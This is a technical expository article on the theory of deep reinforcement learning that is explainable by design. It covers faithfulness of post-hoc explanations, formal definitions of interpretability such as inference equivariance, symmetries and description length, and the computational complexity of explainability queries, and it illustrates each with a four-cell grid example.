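# Theoretical foundations for deep reinforcement learning that is explainable by design

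## What it means for a reinforcement learning agent to be explainable by design

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, or agent, receives a description of its situation, takes an action, and gets a numerical score called the reward. Nobody shows it the right action, so it has to find out which behaviour brings the most reward over time, and some of that reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a controller for people with Type 1 diabetes. The situation is the patient's diet, exercise and weight, the action is a dose of insulin, and the reward is positive while blood sugar stays in a healthy range.

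In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the action. Such networks have learned to play Atari video games from raw pixels and have mastered Go. Researchers have also tried reinforcement learning on sepsis treatment and HIV therapy. The network computes its choice through a long chain of arithmetic with a very large number of learned weights, and a doctor cannot tell from those weights why it raised a patient's dose.

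A reinforcement learning agent is explainable by design if the rule it runs to choose its actions is also what a person reads to understand it. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which leaves the agent's network in place and uses a separate method to explain it afterwards.

### The objective, and a task with four cells

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A policy, written π, is the rule that maps each state to an action. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, state the goal of learning as finding the policy that maximises

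$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $R$ is the reward. The expectation averages over the possible starting states and over chance in the transitions. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

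The value function V(s) is the expected sum of discounted rewards from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected sum if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy, Q, or both.

Kohler and colleagues use a test task that is small enough to work out by hand, but standard algorithms have difficulty learning a readable policy for it. The task is a two-by-two grid, where x is 0.5 on the left and 1.5 on the right, and y is 0.5 at the bottom and 1.5 at the top. The agent can move in four directions. Only actions taken in the bottom-right cell, the goal, earn a reward. Suppose that reward is 1 and the agent stays in the goal once it gets there. With γ = 0.99, the value of the goal is then 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

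One optimal policy for this grid is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. This tree has a single test. If x is at most 1, the agent goes right, and otherwise it goes down. A reader can check the tree in all four cells.

| Cell | x, y | Action | What follows | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5, 1.5 | right | moves to top right | 98.01 |
| Top right | 1.5, 1.5 | down | reaches the goal | 99 |
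| Bottom left | 0.5, 0.5 | right | reaches the goal | 99 |
| Bottom right (goal) | 1.5, 0.5 | down | stays and earns reward | 100 |

No route to the goal is shorter, so no policy does better. A policy with no test would fail, because an agent that always goes right gets stuck in the top-right cell and one that always goes down gets stuck in the bottom-left.

Unlike a list of four actions, the tree also shows that the agent never uses y. This is certain because the tree is the agent. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) points out that a plain table of Q-values is an even simpler readable policy. In the bottom-left cell, going right is worth 99 and going up is worth about 97, so the table shows why the agent prefers right. But a table needs a row for every state, which is practical for four cells but impractical for all the possible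 screens of an Atari game.

### Why an explanation added afterwards can be wrong

An explanation is faithful when it agrees with what the model computes. The best-known evidence that post-hoc explanations of deep agents can be unfaithful concerns saliency maps, which are heatmaps laid over the input to mark the pixels that most affect the output.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested a popular explanation of how trained agents play the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. According to this explanation, agents learn to open a tunnel in the wall and aim the ball through it, and saliency maps do highlight the area around the tunnel. The researchers slid the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel without closing it. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the highlighting should have moved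 with the tunnel. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern.

They found something similar in Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, where the saliency maps kept highlighting the displayed score. Altering the displayed score made the agent play worse, by an amount that depended on the kind of alteration, yet the maps hardly changed. They also collected 46 claims about agents from the literature that were based on saliency maps, and only three came with any further experimental evidence.

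These experiments cover two games and one training algorithm, so they do not show that every post-hoc method fails. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a check that has since become common, in which researchers delete the features that the explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance drops. This check detects a map that highlights irrelevant pixels, but it does not establish what the network does with the relevant ones. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that the problem is structural for deep networks, since nobody has an independent record of the true mechanism to compare an explanation with. They rebuild the Atari console as a system whose every operation is known, so that researchers can test explanation methods against a known mechanism.

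Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues more generally that an explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it, so any explanation worth having separately must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. Even an explanation that reproduces a model's decisions may do so from features that the model never uses. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and concluded that it mattered in COMPAS. But race could matter in their model even if COMPAS does not depend on it, because age and criminal history are correlated with race.

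The same thing can happen in the four-cell grid. The rule "if y is at most 1, go right, otherwise go down" is a false account of the agent, because the agent uses x. But it would correctly predict every move up to the goal for someone who only watched the agent start from the bottom-left or top-right cell. It gives a different move from the agent's own rule only in the top-left cell and, harmlessly, in the goal.

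Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that try to approximate the whole model. It is weaker against a narrow, proven statement about a network, such as "these three inputs determine the action in this state", which can be exactly true without approximating the network.

### What the post-hoc approach keeps

One argument for post-hoc methods is that they leave the agent's performance unchanged, even when the explanation is poor. *TREX* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an opaque network chooses the actions and a separate method interprets it afterwards. *ProtoX* (2022) explains an agent by comparing its situation with typical examples, and its stated goal is fidelity to the given agent, however well or badly that agent plays.

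How much this matters depends on whether readable policies perform worse. *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (2026) assumes "a fundamental trade-off between model performance and explanation quality". Rudin calls it a myth that such a trade-off is necessary. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but the ability to interpret the results and clean up the data brought significant gains. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicted as well as COMPAS.

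I̶t is a long way from those cases to an agent that learns from pixels and gathers its own data.

Rudin and colleagues, writing three years later, knew of no general method for deep reinforcement learning that was both interpretable and high-performing. They also acknowledged that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. This matters for decision trees, whose readability depends largely on being small.

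Later results in reinforcement learning are mixed. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) compared several kinds of policy across tasks. A tree gave the best balance of readability and score on Pong, while a neural network did on the spacecraft-landing task LunarLander. None of the policies solved Seaquest, which has 180 state dimensions. *ReShap* (2026) reports readable policies that perform about as well as deep ones in high-dimensional tasks, but leaves giving each state feature a meaning to future work. The trade-off between readability and performance therefore varies from task to task.

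### Which object picks the action

Researchers have not settled on terms for the contrast between the two approaches. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reserves "interpretability" for a property of the model and "explainability" for external, usually post-hoc, methods. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vouros, 2023) defines interpretability as the ability to supply the content of an explanation, and explainability as the ability to present that content to a user. Other authors use the two words as synonyms. A reader therefore cannot tell from the word "explainable" in a title which kind of agent the paper is about.

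A safer test is to ask which component chooses the actions when the agent runs. Suppose an engineer trains a network and then trains a decision tree to imitate it, which is called distillation. If the tree then replaces the network, the agent is explainable by design, provided people can read the tree. The same tree is a post-hoc explanation, and may be wrong, if the network keeps choosing the actions.

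A robot that writes out its reasoning before it moves may be choosing its actions some other way. For the strong kind of faithfulness, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) requires the decision to depend causally on the written steps. Testing this means changing the text and checking whether the action changes.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, note that decision trees extracted from neural networks are explicit and executable but often too large for anyone to understand reliably.

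### What a theory has to supply

Rudin and colleagues made interpretable reinforcement learning the last of their ten grand challenges and split it into three questions. Which constraints lead to a policy that is both accurate and interpretable? Under what assumptions does an interpretable policy exist that is as accurate as the black box? Can one simplify or interpret the state space? For the second question, they wanted a simple test that could be run before anyone builds an algorithm to find such a policy.

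Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) announced InterpPol, a workshop on interpretable policies, in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. They said the field's biggest challenge was its lack of definitions and a common paradigm, and pointed out that nobody had tools for comparing different forms of policy, such as a tree and a program.

Researchers have built many explainable reinforcement learning methods but evaluated fewer of them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, with a cutoff of 2024, and counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque one. The count of 54 is generous because it includes 20 works on hierarchical policies, only 12 of which focus on interpretability. Of 238 papers squarely within the field, 55 compare their method with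 another explanation method, and 55 ran a user study.

A theory of explainability by design would have to supply seven things, and the grid helps to show why.

- A definition that someone can check. The one-test tree is readable on any sensible account, but a tree with ten thousand leaves is the same kind of object and nobody can follow it. The definition has to say where the line falls.
- A cost for answering questions. "Does y ever matter?" takes one glance at the tree. For a large network the same question may call for a very long search.
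- Inputs with fixed meaning. The tree makes sense because x is the horizontal position. If x were the output of a vision network that usually tracks horizontal position, the rule would read exactly the same and would sometimes mislead.
- A proof that a good interpretable policy exists. In the grid one test is enough and zero tests are too few. For a harder task the designer needs to know something similar before spending months looking for a small tree.
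- A training method with guarantees. Knowing that a good tree exists does not produce it, and a designer also needs a bound on how far the trained policy may fall short of the best one.
- Reasons that concern the future. The tree shows that the agent goes right from the top-left cell but not why. The reason is that the goal is two moves away, and the goal appears nowhere in the rule.
- A test of the finished agent that it could fail. Someone has to find out whether actual readers, given the policy, can predict what the agent will do and notice when it is wrong.

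## Defining when a policy counts as understood

A person is usually said to understand a model if they can simulate it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called this simulatability, and it has two senses. The first is that a person can take in the whole model at once, which is how *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) reads Lipton. The second is that a person can work out the model's output for a given input by hand, with reasonable error and in reasonable time, which is what *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tries to measure. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) requires both.

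A policy can have decisions that are easy to work out by hand but be too large to remember, or the reverse. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten tests for any one decision, so a patient person can work out each action, but nobody can keep all 1,023 tests in mind. A policy that picks whichever action starts the best sequence of twenty moves can be stated in one line, but with four actions there are about a trillion sequences to compare.

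A designer cannot tell from either sense what to build. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that simple rules do not help if there are very many of them, but gives no number. According to *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, the right level of simplicity depends on the user, although Lipton expected this ambiguity to span only a few orders of magnitude because everyone's cognition is limited. On that view, a tree with three leaves is clearly simple enough and one with ten thousand is not, but a designer still has no basis for choosing between fifteen and sixty. In practice, researchers often cap the depth of their trees, as in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*.

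There is also no agreed way to measure simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability* surveyed people with multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output. Earlier work compared people's estimates of a linear model's output with the real value. Both methods score a finished model, but a designer also needs a condition to aim for before building one.

### Two routes to the same answer

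*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) proposes a condition for when a model counts as understood. In its definition, the model is a function m from inputs to outputs, a function h represents how the user reasons, and a translation τ puts the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms.

There are then two routes from an input x to an answer the user understands. One can run the model and translate its output, or translate the input and let the user reason from there. The model is interpretable for this user, through this translation, if both routes always end in the same place:

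$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

Barbiero and colleagues call this condition inference equivariance. Mathematicians would draw it as a square of arrows and say that the diagram commutes.

The four-cell grid is a good test. Suppose the agent's program outputs 1 for right and 2 for down, and the translation turns x into "left column" or "right column" and y into "top row" or "bottom row". One user reasons with the column rule, which says to go right in the left column and down otherwise. Another uses the false row rule from earlier, which says to go right in the bottom row and down otherwise.

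| Cell | Model's output, translated | Column rule | Row rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left column, top row | 1, right | right | down (wrong) |
| Right column, top row | 2, down | down | down |
| Left column, bottom row | 1, right | right | right |
| Right column, bottom row (goal) | 2, down | down | right (wrong) |

The diagram commutes in all four cells for the first user, so the policy is interpretable to them. For the second user, it commutes in only two cells. Barbiero and colleagues regard interpretability as a matter of degree and treat such cases as partial interpretability. The translation must also be correct, because someone who had the x-axis backwards and called x = 0.5 the right column would get the wrong action everywhere, even with the column rule.

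The definition makes part of simulatability exact. Barbiero and colleagues present it as a formal version of Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's proposal that a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. The equation requires correct predictions but has no term for the user's time or effort, so a user who needs a year for each prediction still satisfies it.

### Why checking takes so many cases, and when fewer are enough

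A full check has to cover every possible input, because agreement on a sample does not guarantee agreement on the rest. With $D$ yes-or-no variables, there are $2^D$ possible inputs. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 100 such variables, which gives about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possible images. Barbiero and colleagues say this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but that number is usually estimated at around $10^{80}$. Checking every image would still be infeasible, since it would take about 40 trillion years at a billion images a second.

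Their way out is to check the model on a few concepts instead of on raw inputs. This works under three conditions:

- The concepts are lossless. There are far fewer of them than there are inputs, and they keep nearly all the information that the inputs carry about the output.
- The output depends on nothing else. Once someone knows the values of the concepts, no raw input tells them anything more about the output. Barbiero and colleagues call this conditional interpretability.
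- The translation is sound. The user's word applies to the same objects as the model's concept. Translating "red" as the Latin *rubrum* is sound, and translating it as *unum* ("one") is not, because there are red things that are not the digit one.

The theorem is that a user can verify inference equivariance in fewer than exp(D) steps if and only if these conditions hold for some set of K concepts, with K smaller than D. The conditions are sufficient because, if the output depends only on K yes-or-no concepts, there are at most $2^K$ combinations to check, and each check covers every input with that combination. Twenty concepts give about a million combinations, which a computer can check in moments. In the grid, the concept "left column" alone determines the action, so two checks replace four.

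The "only if" half is much weaker. Its proof assumes that the checker has to go through a table row by row, but there are other ways to check. If the model and the user's rule are both known to be linear, agreement on D + 1 well-chosen inputs proves agreement everywhere, without any concepts. Taken literally, the bound is also easy to meet, because brute force on yes-or-no inputs takes $2^D$ checks, which is already fewer than exp(D). Designers can still conclude from the theorem that a small set of sound concepts makes checking feasible.

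The theorem also does not account for the work of showing that the translation is sound. Suppose an Atari agent uses the concept "ball is left of paddle". To establish soundness, someone has to show that the concept is on for exactly those screens where a person would say the ball is left of the paddle, which is a claim about every possible screen. The difficult part is now checking the concepts rather than the decision rule. Fitting the data does not prove soundness, since Barbiero and colleagues give an example where the diagram commutes although two concepts have swapped meanings. The problem of identifiability is whether data can rule out such swaps.

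### Starting from what the user can do

A follow-up, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), argues that predicting a model's output is "essential (but not enough)", because the user must also be able to reason about how the model reaches it. Its example is a model that computes exclusive-or, which is likely to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A student who thinks only in weighted sums cannot reproduce this, because no weighted sum separates unequal inputs from equal ones. A researcher who also allows a correction for the case where both inputs are 1 can reproduce it. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

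That paper proposed four symmetries, which are changes that must preserve some property of the model. Later in 2026, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, rebuilt the theory from explicit premises about the user. They assume a "bounded formal user" with a fixed vocabulary, a way of judging how well each word applies to an object, and limited time or computing power. Three premises follow, and each becomes a testable symmetry.

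The model and the user must share concepts. If a change to an object makes a word apply more strongly in the user's judgement, the model's score for that word must go up as well. In symbols, for a word w, an object z and a changed object z′,

$$c^{\text{user}}_w(z') > c^{\text{user}}_w(z) \;\Rightarrow\; c^{\text{model}}_w(z') > c^{\text{model}}_w(z)$$

Only the direction of change matters, because the units are arbitrary. In the grid, moving the agent one cell to the right makes it further right for any observer and raises x, so x passes the test whether the programmer measures it in cells or centimetres. Real models can fail this test. Barbiero and colleagues made a series of increasingly red copies of a handwritten digit and tested how three vision-language models ranked them. In most cases the models ranked the copies differently from one another, and their rankings were far from the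 true order. Two of the models sometimes changed their answer when the images swapped places.

The second premise is that the shared concepts determine the output, so a change that leaves every concept the same must also leave the output the same. The tree satisfies this because moving up or down within a column changes neither "left column" nor the action. For a neural network, the researchers consider small changes to the input and check whether every direction that alters the output also alters some concept. Their score runs from 0 for a perfect pass to 1 for complete failure. The language model Qwen2.5 scored above 0.8 when its written reasoning was treated as the concepts, so its predictions depended largely on information outside that text. Steerling-8B, a language model built around some 33,000 labelled concepts, scored below 0.1 using only the 500 or so most active ones. That is still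 a lot for someone to read, but cutting the number to 16 made the model's predictions worse.

The third premise limits how the model may combine concepts. The combination has to come from a family of functions that the user can reason about, and the theory describes the family by the changes that its members survive. Take a user who can handle straight lines. For a linear function f, averaging the values at equal distances on either side of a point gives back the value at that point:

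$$f(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(c+\delta) + f(c-\delta)\big)$$

The function $c^2$ fails because the average is $c^2 + \delta^2$. For a user who thinks in cases, as with a decision tree, the output must stay constant within each region, and the user sets the regions' boundaries in advance.

This comes much closer to a design rule than simulatability does, because a designer can add each symmetry to training as a penalty or build it into the architecture. But the third symmetry controls the shape of a function much better than its size. A linear function of ten thousand concepts passes the averaging test, and a tree with ten thousand leaves passes the region test if the user has drawn ten thousand regions. *The Standard Interpretable Model* gives the example of a rule with a thousand conditions that no human could process. One of its worked cases removes particular concepts from a function, which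 someone has to specify, but none sets a general limit on size, so the choice between fifteen and sixty leaves is still open.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

Size is what Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, put at the centre of their definition. They start from the principle of minimum description length, which holds that the best account of some data is the one that lets you transmit the data in the fewest bits, counting both the account and the corrections to it. In their version, the model's behaviour takes the place of the data:

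$$L(\text{behaviour}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{explanation})$$

The first term on the right is the explanation's complexity, and the second is its lack of faithfulness, measured as the number of bits needed to correct the explanation. Since researchers can inspect the model directly, Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on how wrong the explanation may be and look for the least complex one within that limit, rather than simply minimising the sum.

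By a rough count, listing the action for each of the grid's four cells takes 8 bits, because choosing one of four actions takes 2. The one-test tree takes 5 bits, 1 to say whether it tests x or y and 2 for the action on each branch. "Always go right" takes 2 bits, but it is wrong in two cells. Marking which cells are wrong takes 4 more bits and supplying the correct actions takes another 4, for a total of 10. Of these, the tree is the shortest description that needs no correction.

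On this account, an explanation must match the policy's behaviour and also let a reader reconstruct, within a set tolerance, what each explained part of the model computes. The second requirement excludes explanations that produce the right outputs through a different computation, which is the usual worry about post-hoc methods.

Gauderis and colleagues then split the description length into two parts. The representation cost covers writing down the model's parts and how they connect, and a computer can measure it. The interpretation cost covers working out what the parts mean to a person, and it varies from reader to reader. Their sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation. By this measure, compressing a model improves the explanation only if it lowers the representation cost by at least as much as it raises the interpretation cost. A tree that tests "feature 17" of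 a vision network is as short as one that tests x, but its reader first has to find out what feature 17 is.

Nobody has a general way to measure how hard a model is for people to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues show that compression is certain to help if the coding scheme already gives shorter codes to models that people find easier to interpret. To use this result, a designer would have to know beforehand which models those are, and that is much of what the definition was supposed to settle.

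Standard complexity measures assume a reader with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a human. For example, a policy that compares a trillion sequences can be described in one line, but no person could carry out the comparisons. Description length therefore indicates whether someone can take in the whole policy, but not whether they can work out an action by hand. Computational complexity theory measures that effort separately for each type of question.

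Symmetries give designers a condition they can build in from the start, though Gauderis and colleagues find them hard to apply to a black box that was never made to satisfy them. Description length can rank every model, but it sets no threshold for when a policy counts as understood. If two trees earn the same reward and test the same familiar features, the one with fifteen leaves ranks above the one with sixty, but the ranking does not show that fifteen is few enough.

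### Objections to the definitions

Without further restrictions, inference equivariance is too weak to define interpretability because it excludes nothing. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation. One can choose a user whose reasoning is an exact copy of the model, or put the policy's decisions into the translation. For example, a translation could describe every cell of the grid as either "a place where this agent goes right" or "a place where this agent goes down". The diagram then commutes for any policy that only goes right or down, and the user just reads out the answer. Gauderis and colleagues cite a related result by Sutter and others that one can map any explanation onto any neural network unless one assumes that the network represents concepts in a simple linear way.

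The definition should fix the vocabulary and the user's way of reasoning before anyone looks at the policy. Soundness then becomes a meaningful requirement, because it can't be met with a description such as "a place where this agent goes right", which nobody can apply to a cell without already knowing the agent.

But fixing the user requires knowledge about that user, which these theories mostly assume. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, the properties of the user's mental models are "assumed to be given". *The Standard Interpretable Model* takes human scores for each concept as data and adds that, once the premises are in place, checking them requires no user study. It reserves user studies for choosing the premises and for claims that a person can predict the model. This division is reasonable, but the work that involves people still has to be done.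 The experiment on redness used known colour intensity in place of human judgement, and the small language models were trained with 623 concepts that an automatic pipeline had extracted. A model could satisfy all three symmetries for an imagined user who is nothing like the doctor or engineer relying on it. The survey on formulas shows that researchers can collect at least some of the missing evidence.

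*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) raises two further objections to the version with four symmetries. The first is that the theory does not specify how a broken symmetry leads to a concrete failure. The second is that requiring explanations to respect human-friendly symmetries may create a streetlight effect, in which researchers look only where they can already see and overlook structure that does not respect those symmetries, even when it affects what the model does.

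The later version partly answers the first objection, because it measures how badly a model breaks each symmetry. But nobody can say from this score how many wrong predictions a user will make about a model that scores 0.1 instead of 0, or how much harm they will cause.

### When the output changes the next input

These definitions leave a bigger gap for reinforcement learning agents, because they all concern a function that takes one input and gives one output. A policy is such a function, but each action also helps determine the next input. People who rely on an agent usually want to know where it will end up, and someone who predicts its individual actions well may still fail to predict that.

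In the grid, for example, one user might believe the row rule, which is wrong in two of the four cells. Another might believe that the agent goes right everywhere except in the goal, where it goes down. This belief is wrong only in the top-right cell, so it does better by inference equivariance. Both users could then forecast the agent's total discounted reward by following their own rule through the grid.

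| Starting cell | Agent's actual return | Forecast from row rule | Forecast from "right, except in the goal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 98.01 | 98.01 | 0 |
| Top right | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Goal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Actions predicted correctly | | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Every forecast from the row rule is correct. From the top-left cell, the rule moves the agent down and then right instead of right and then down, but both routes reach the goal in two moves. The other user expects the agent to get stuck permanently in the top-right corner.

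It is possible to bound the damage. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the user knows how the world responds to actions. Let ε be the share of its time that the agent spends in states where the user predicts the wrong action, with later steps discounted by γ. A wrong prediction can throw off the forecast by at most 1/(1 − γ), the value of earning full reward forever. Adding up these errors along the agent's path gives

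$$|\text{actual return} - \text{forecast}| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100 and the bound is 10,000 times ε, so in the worst case an error rate of 1% makes the forecast worthless. The grid comes close to this worst case. An agent starting from the top left spends one step in the top-right cell, which is 0.99% of its discounted time. The bound therefore allows an error of 99, and the actual error is 98.01. Such a bound also provides the kind of link between a broken condition and a practical failure that Joshi and colleagues ask for.

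A definition over trajectories, meaning whole sequences of states and actions, would need more ingredients than the one-step version. The user needs a rule for the agent's actions and also a model of how the world responds. Three things then have to hold in every state the agent can reach:

- The user's rule gives the agent's action, as in inference equivariance.
- The user's description of the current state, together with the action, is enough to predict the description of the next state with the right probabilities.
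- The description is enough to predict the reward.

If all three hold exactly and the user knows the description of the starting state, the user can predict each step in turn for as long as the agent runs. Meeting these conditions can require more concepts than predicting the action alone. In the grid, knowing whether the agent is in the left column is enough to predict its action and its next column, because the agent moves from left to right and then stays on the right. But the right column contains both the goal and a cell that earns nothing, so the user also needs to know the row to tell whether the agent is being rewarded, even though the policy never uses the row.

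Exact agreement is too strict a requirement for a large task, so the definition would need a tolerance that depends on which states the agent visits. But the policy determines which states those are. If an engineer corrects a single action, the agent may start to reach new states, where the user may never have had to predict its behaviour.

The definition would also have to cover agents with memory. The policies above are memoryless, meaning they use only the current observation. An agent with memory in effect takes its whole history as input. There are $2^{1000}$ possible histories of ten frames of a ten-by-ten black-and-white image, so the user would need a short description of the agent's memory as well as of the screen.

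Finally, the user's effort grows with the length of the trajectory. A user can easily simulate the one-test tree for a single step. But simulating it for a thousand steps to find out whether a robot reaches the door takes a thousand tests and a thousand predictions about how the world will respond, which is too much work to do by hand.

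## Choosing the questions a policy must answer and what answering costs

People who rely on a policy usually have a particular question about it and rarely want to simulate all of it. A doctor may want to know what would have had to be different for the agent to give a smaller dose, or whether the agent ever takes a patient's age into account. A designer can start from such questions and look for a kind of policy that makes them easy to answer.

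*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a definition. An explainability query is a precisely stated question about a model's decision. For a given query, one class of models, such as decision trees, is more interpretable than another, such as neural networks, if the query is computationally easier to answer for the first class.

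"Easier" means that the problem falls into a lower complexity class. These classes group problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, which here includes the model itself. Five of them matter:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows like a fixed power of the size, such as its square.
- NP contains yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, although finding the proof may take far longer.
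- coNP is the same with "no" in place of "yes".
- Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve any NP problem in one step. A typical one is whether some choice works against every possible response.
- #P contains the problems of counting how many solutions there are.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Computer scientists strongly believe, but have not proved, that P is smaller than NP. If they are right, no polynomial-time method solves every case of a problem complete for any of the other four classes.

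### Four queries

Barceló and colleagues study models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, so a policy with two actions fits. Applied to a policy in a given state, their queries are:

- Minimum change: can changing at most k features change the action?
- Minimum sufficient reason: is there a set of at most k features whose current values guarantee the action, whatever the other features are?
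- Checking a sufficient reason: do these particular features guarantee the action?
- Counting completions: if these features keep their values and the others vary freely, in how many of the resulting states does the policy take a given action?

In symbols, a set of features S is a sufficient reason for the action π(s) if

$$\pi(s') = \pi(s) \quad \text{for every } s' \text{ with } s'_i = s_i \text{ for all } i \in S$$

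In the bottom-left cell of the four-cell grid, x and y are both 0.5 and the one-test tree sends the agent right. Holding x at 0.5 and letting y vary gives the two cells in the left column. The agent goes right in both, so x alone is a sufficient reason. Holding y at 0.5 and letting x vary gives the bottom-left cell, where the agent goes right, and the goal, where it goes down, so y alone is not sufficient. The empty set is not sufficient either, because the policy does not take the same action everywhere. The minimum sufficient reason is therefore x.

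With two features, anyone can go through the cases. With 100 yes-or-no features, fixing one of them still leaves 2⁹⁹ states, which is too many to try. The cost then depends on whether the model offers a shortcut. Barceló and colleagues compared three classes:

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
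| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The decision diagrams here are like decision trees except that branches may merge, and no path tests the same feature twice. A perceptron is a linear model that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold.

A tree offers a shortcut because each leaf covers a block of states. To check a sufficient reason, a program discards the leaves that contradict the fixed values and tests whether the rest all give the same action. For a tree with 1,024 leaves, that takes at most 1,024 checks instead of 2⁹⁹. Counting also uses the leaves, by adding up the sizes of their blocks. Multilayer networks have no general shortcut because they can reproduce any logical circuit, so questions about them include hard questions about logical formulas.

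The minimum sufficient reason problem is NP-complete even for plain decision trees. Each candidate set of features is easy to check, but there may be too many to check them all. Fifty features, for example, have about 10 billion subsets of size ten. For a perceptron, a program can avoid this search by ranking the features by how strongly each one pushes the total towards the current decision, keeping the top k, and checking whether the others could overturn the decision.

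Counting, by contrast, is easier for trees than for perceptrons. For a perceptron, it amounts to counting the combinations of weights whose sum stays within a limit, which is #P-complete. Counting is still easier for perceptrons than for multilayer networks, because an efficient algorithm can approximate the count, or compute it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers.

Whether a tree or a linear model is better therefore depends on the question. Based on this table, a linear policy is better if doctors mostly want the shortest justification for a dose, and a tree is better if they want to know how often the agent would give the same dose to patients who share certain features.

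The path to a leaf may include tests that aren't needed to justify the action. Suppose the grid's tree tested y first and then x on both branches. It would choose the same actions, but its path for the bottom-left cell would be "y at most 1, x at most 1, go right", although the test on x alone is enough. A program can remove unneeded tests one by one in polynomial time. None of the remaining tests can then be dropped, but removing tests in a different order might have left a shorter reason.

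### One decision or all of them

The queries above are local, since each concerns the decision in one state, while "Does the agent ever use the patient's age?" is global. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is a sufficient reason in every state. They call a feature locally redundant if it appears in no minimal sufficient reason for the decision at hand, and globally redundant if it is locally redundant in every state.

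| Query | Decision diagrams: local / global | Perceptrons: local / global | Multilayer networks: local / global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete / P | P / coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete / coNP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P / P | P / coNP-complete | coNP-complete / coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | coNP-complete / P | coNP-complete / coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete / coNP-complete |

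(Π₂ᵖ is to Σ₂ᵖ as coNP is to NP.)

For trees and networks, the minimum sufficient reason is easier to find globally, across every state, than for a single state. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, but Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason. It consists of exactly those features that can change the output on their own in at least one state, so a program can test the features one at a time instead of searching through combinations.

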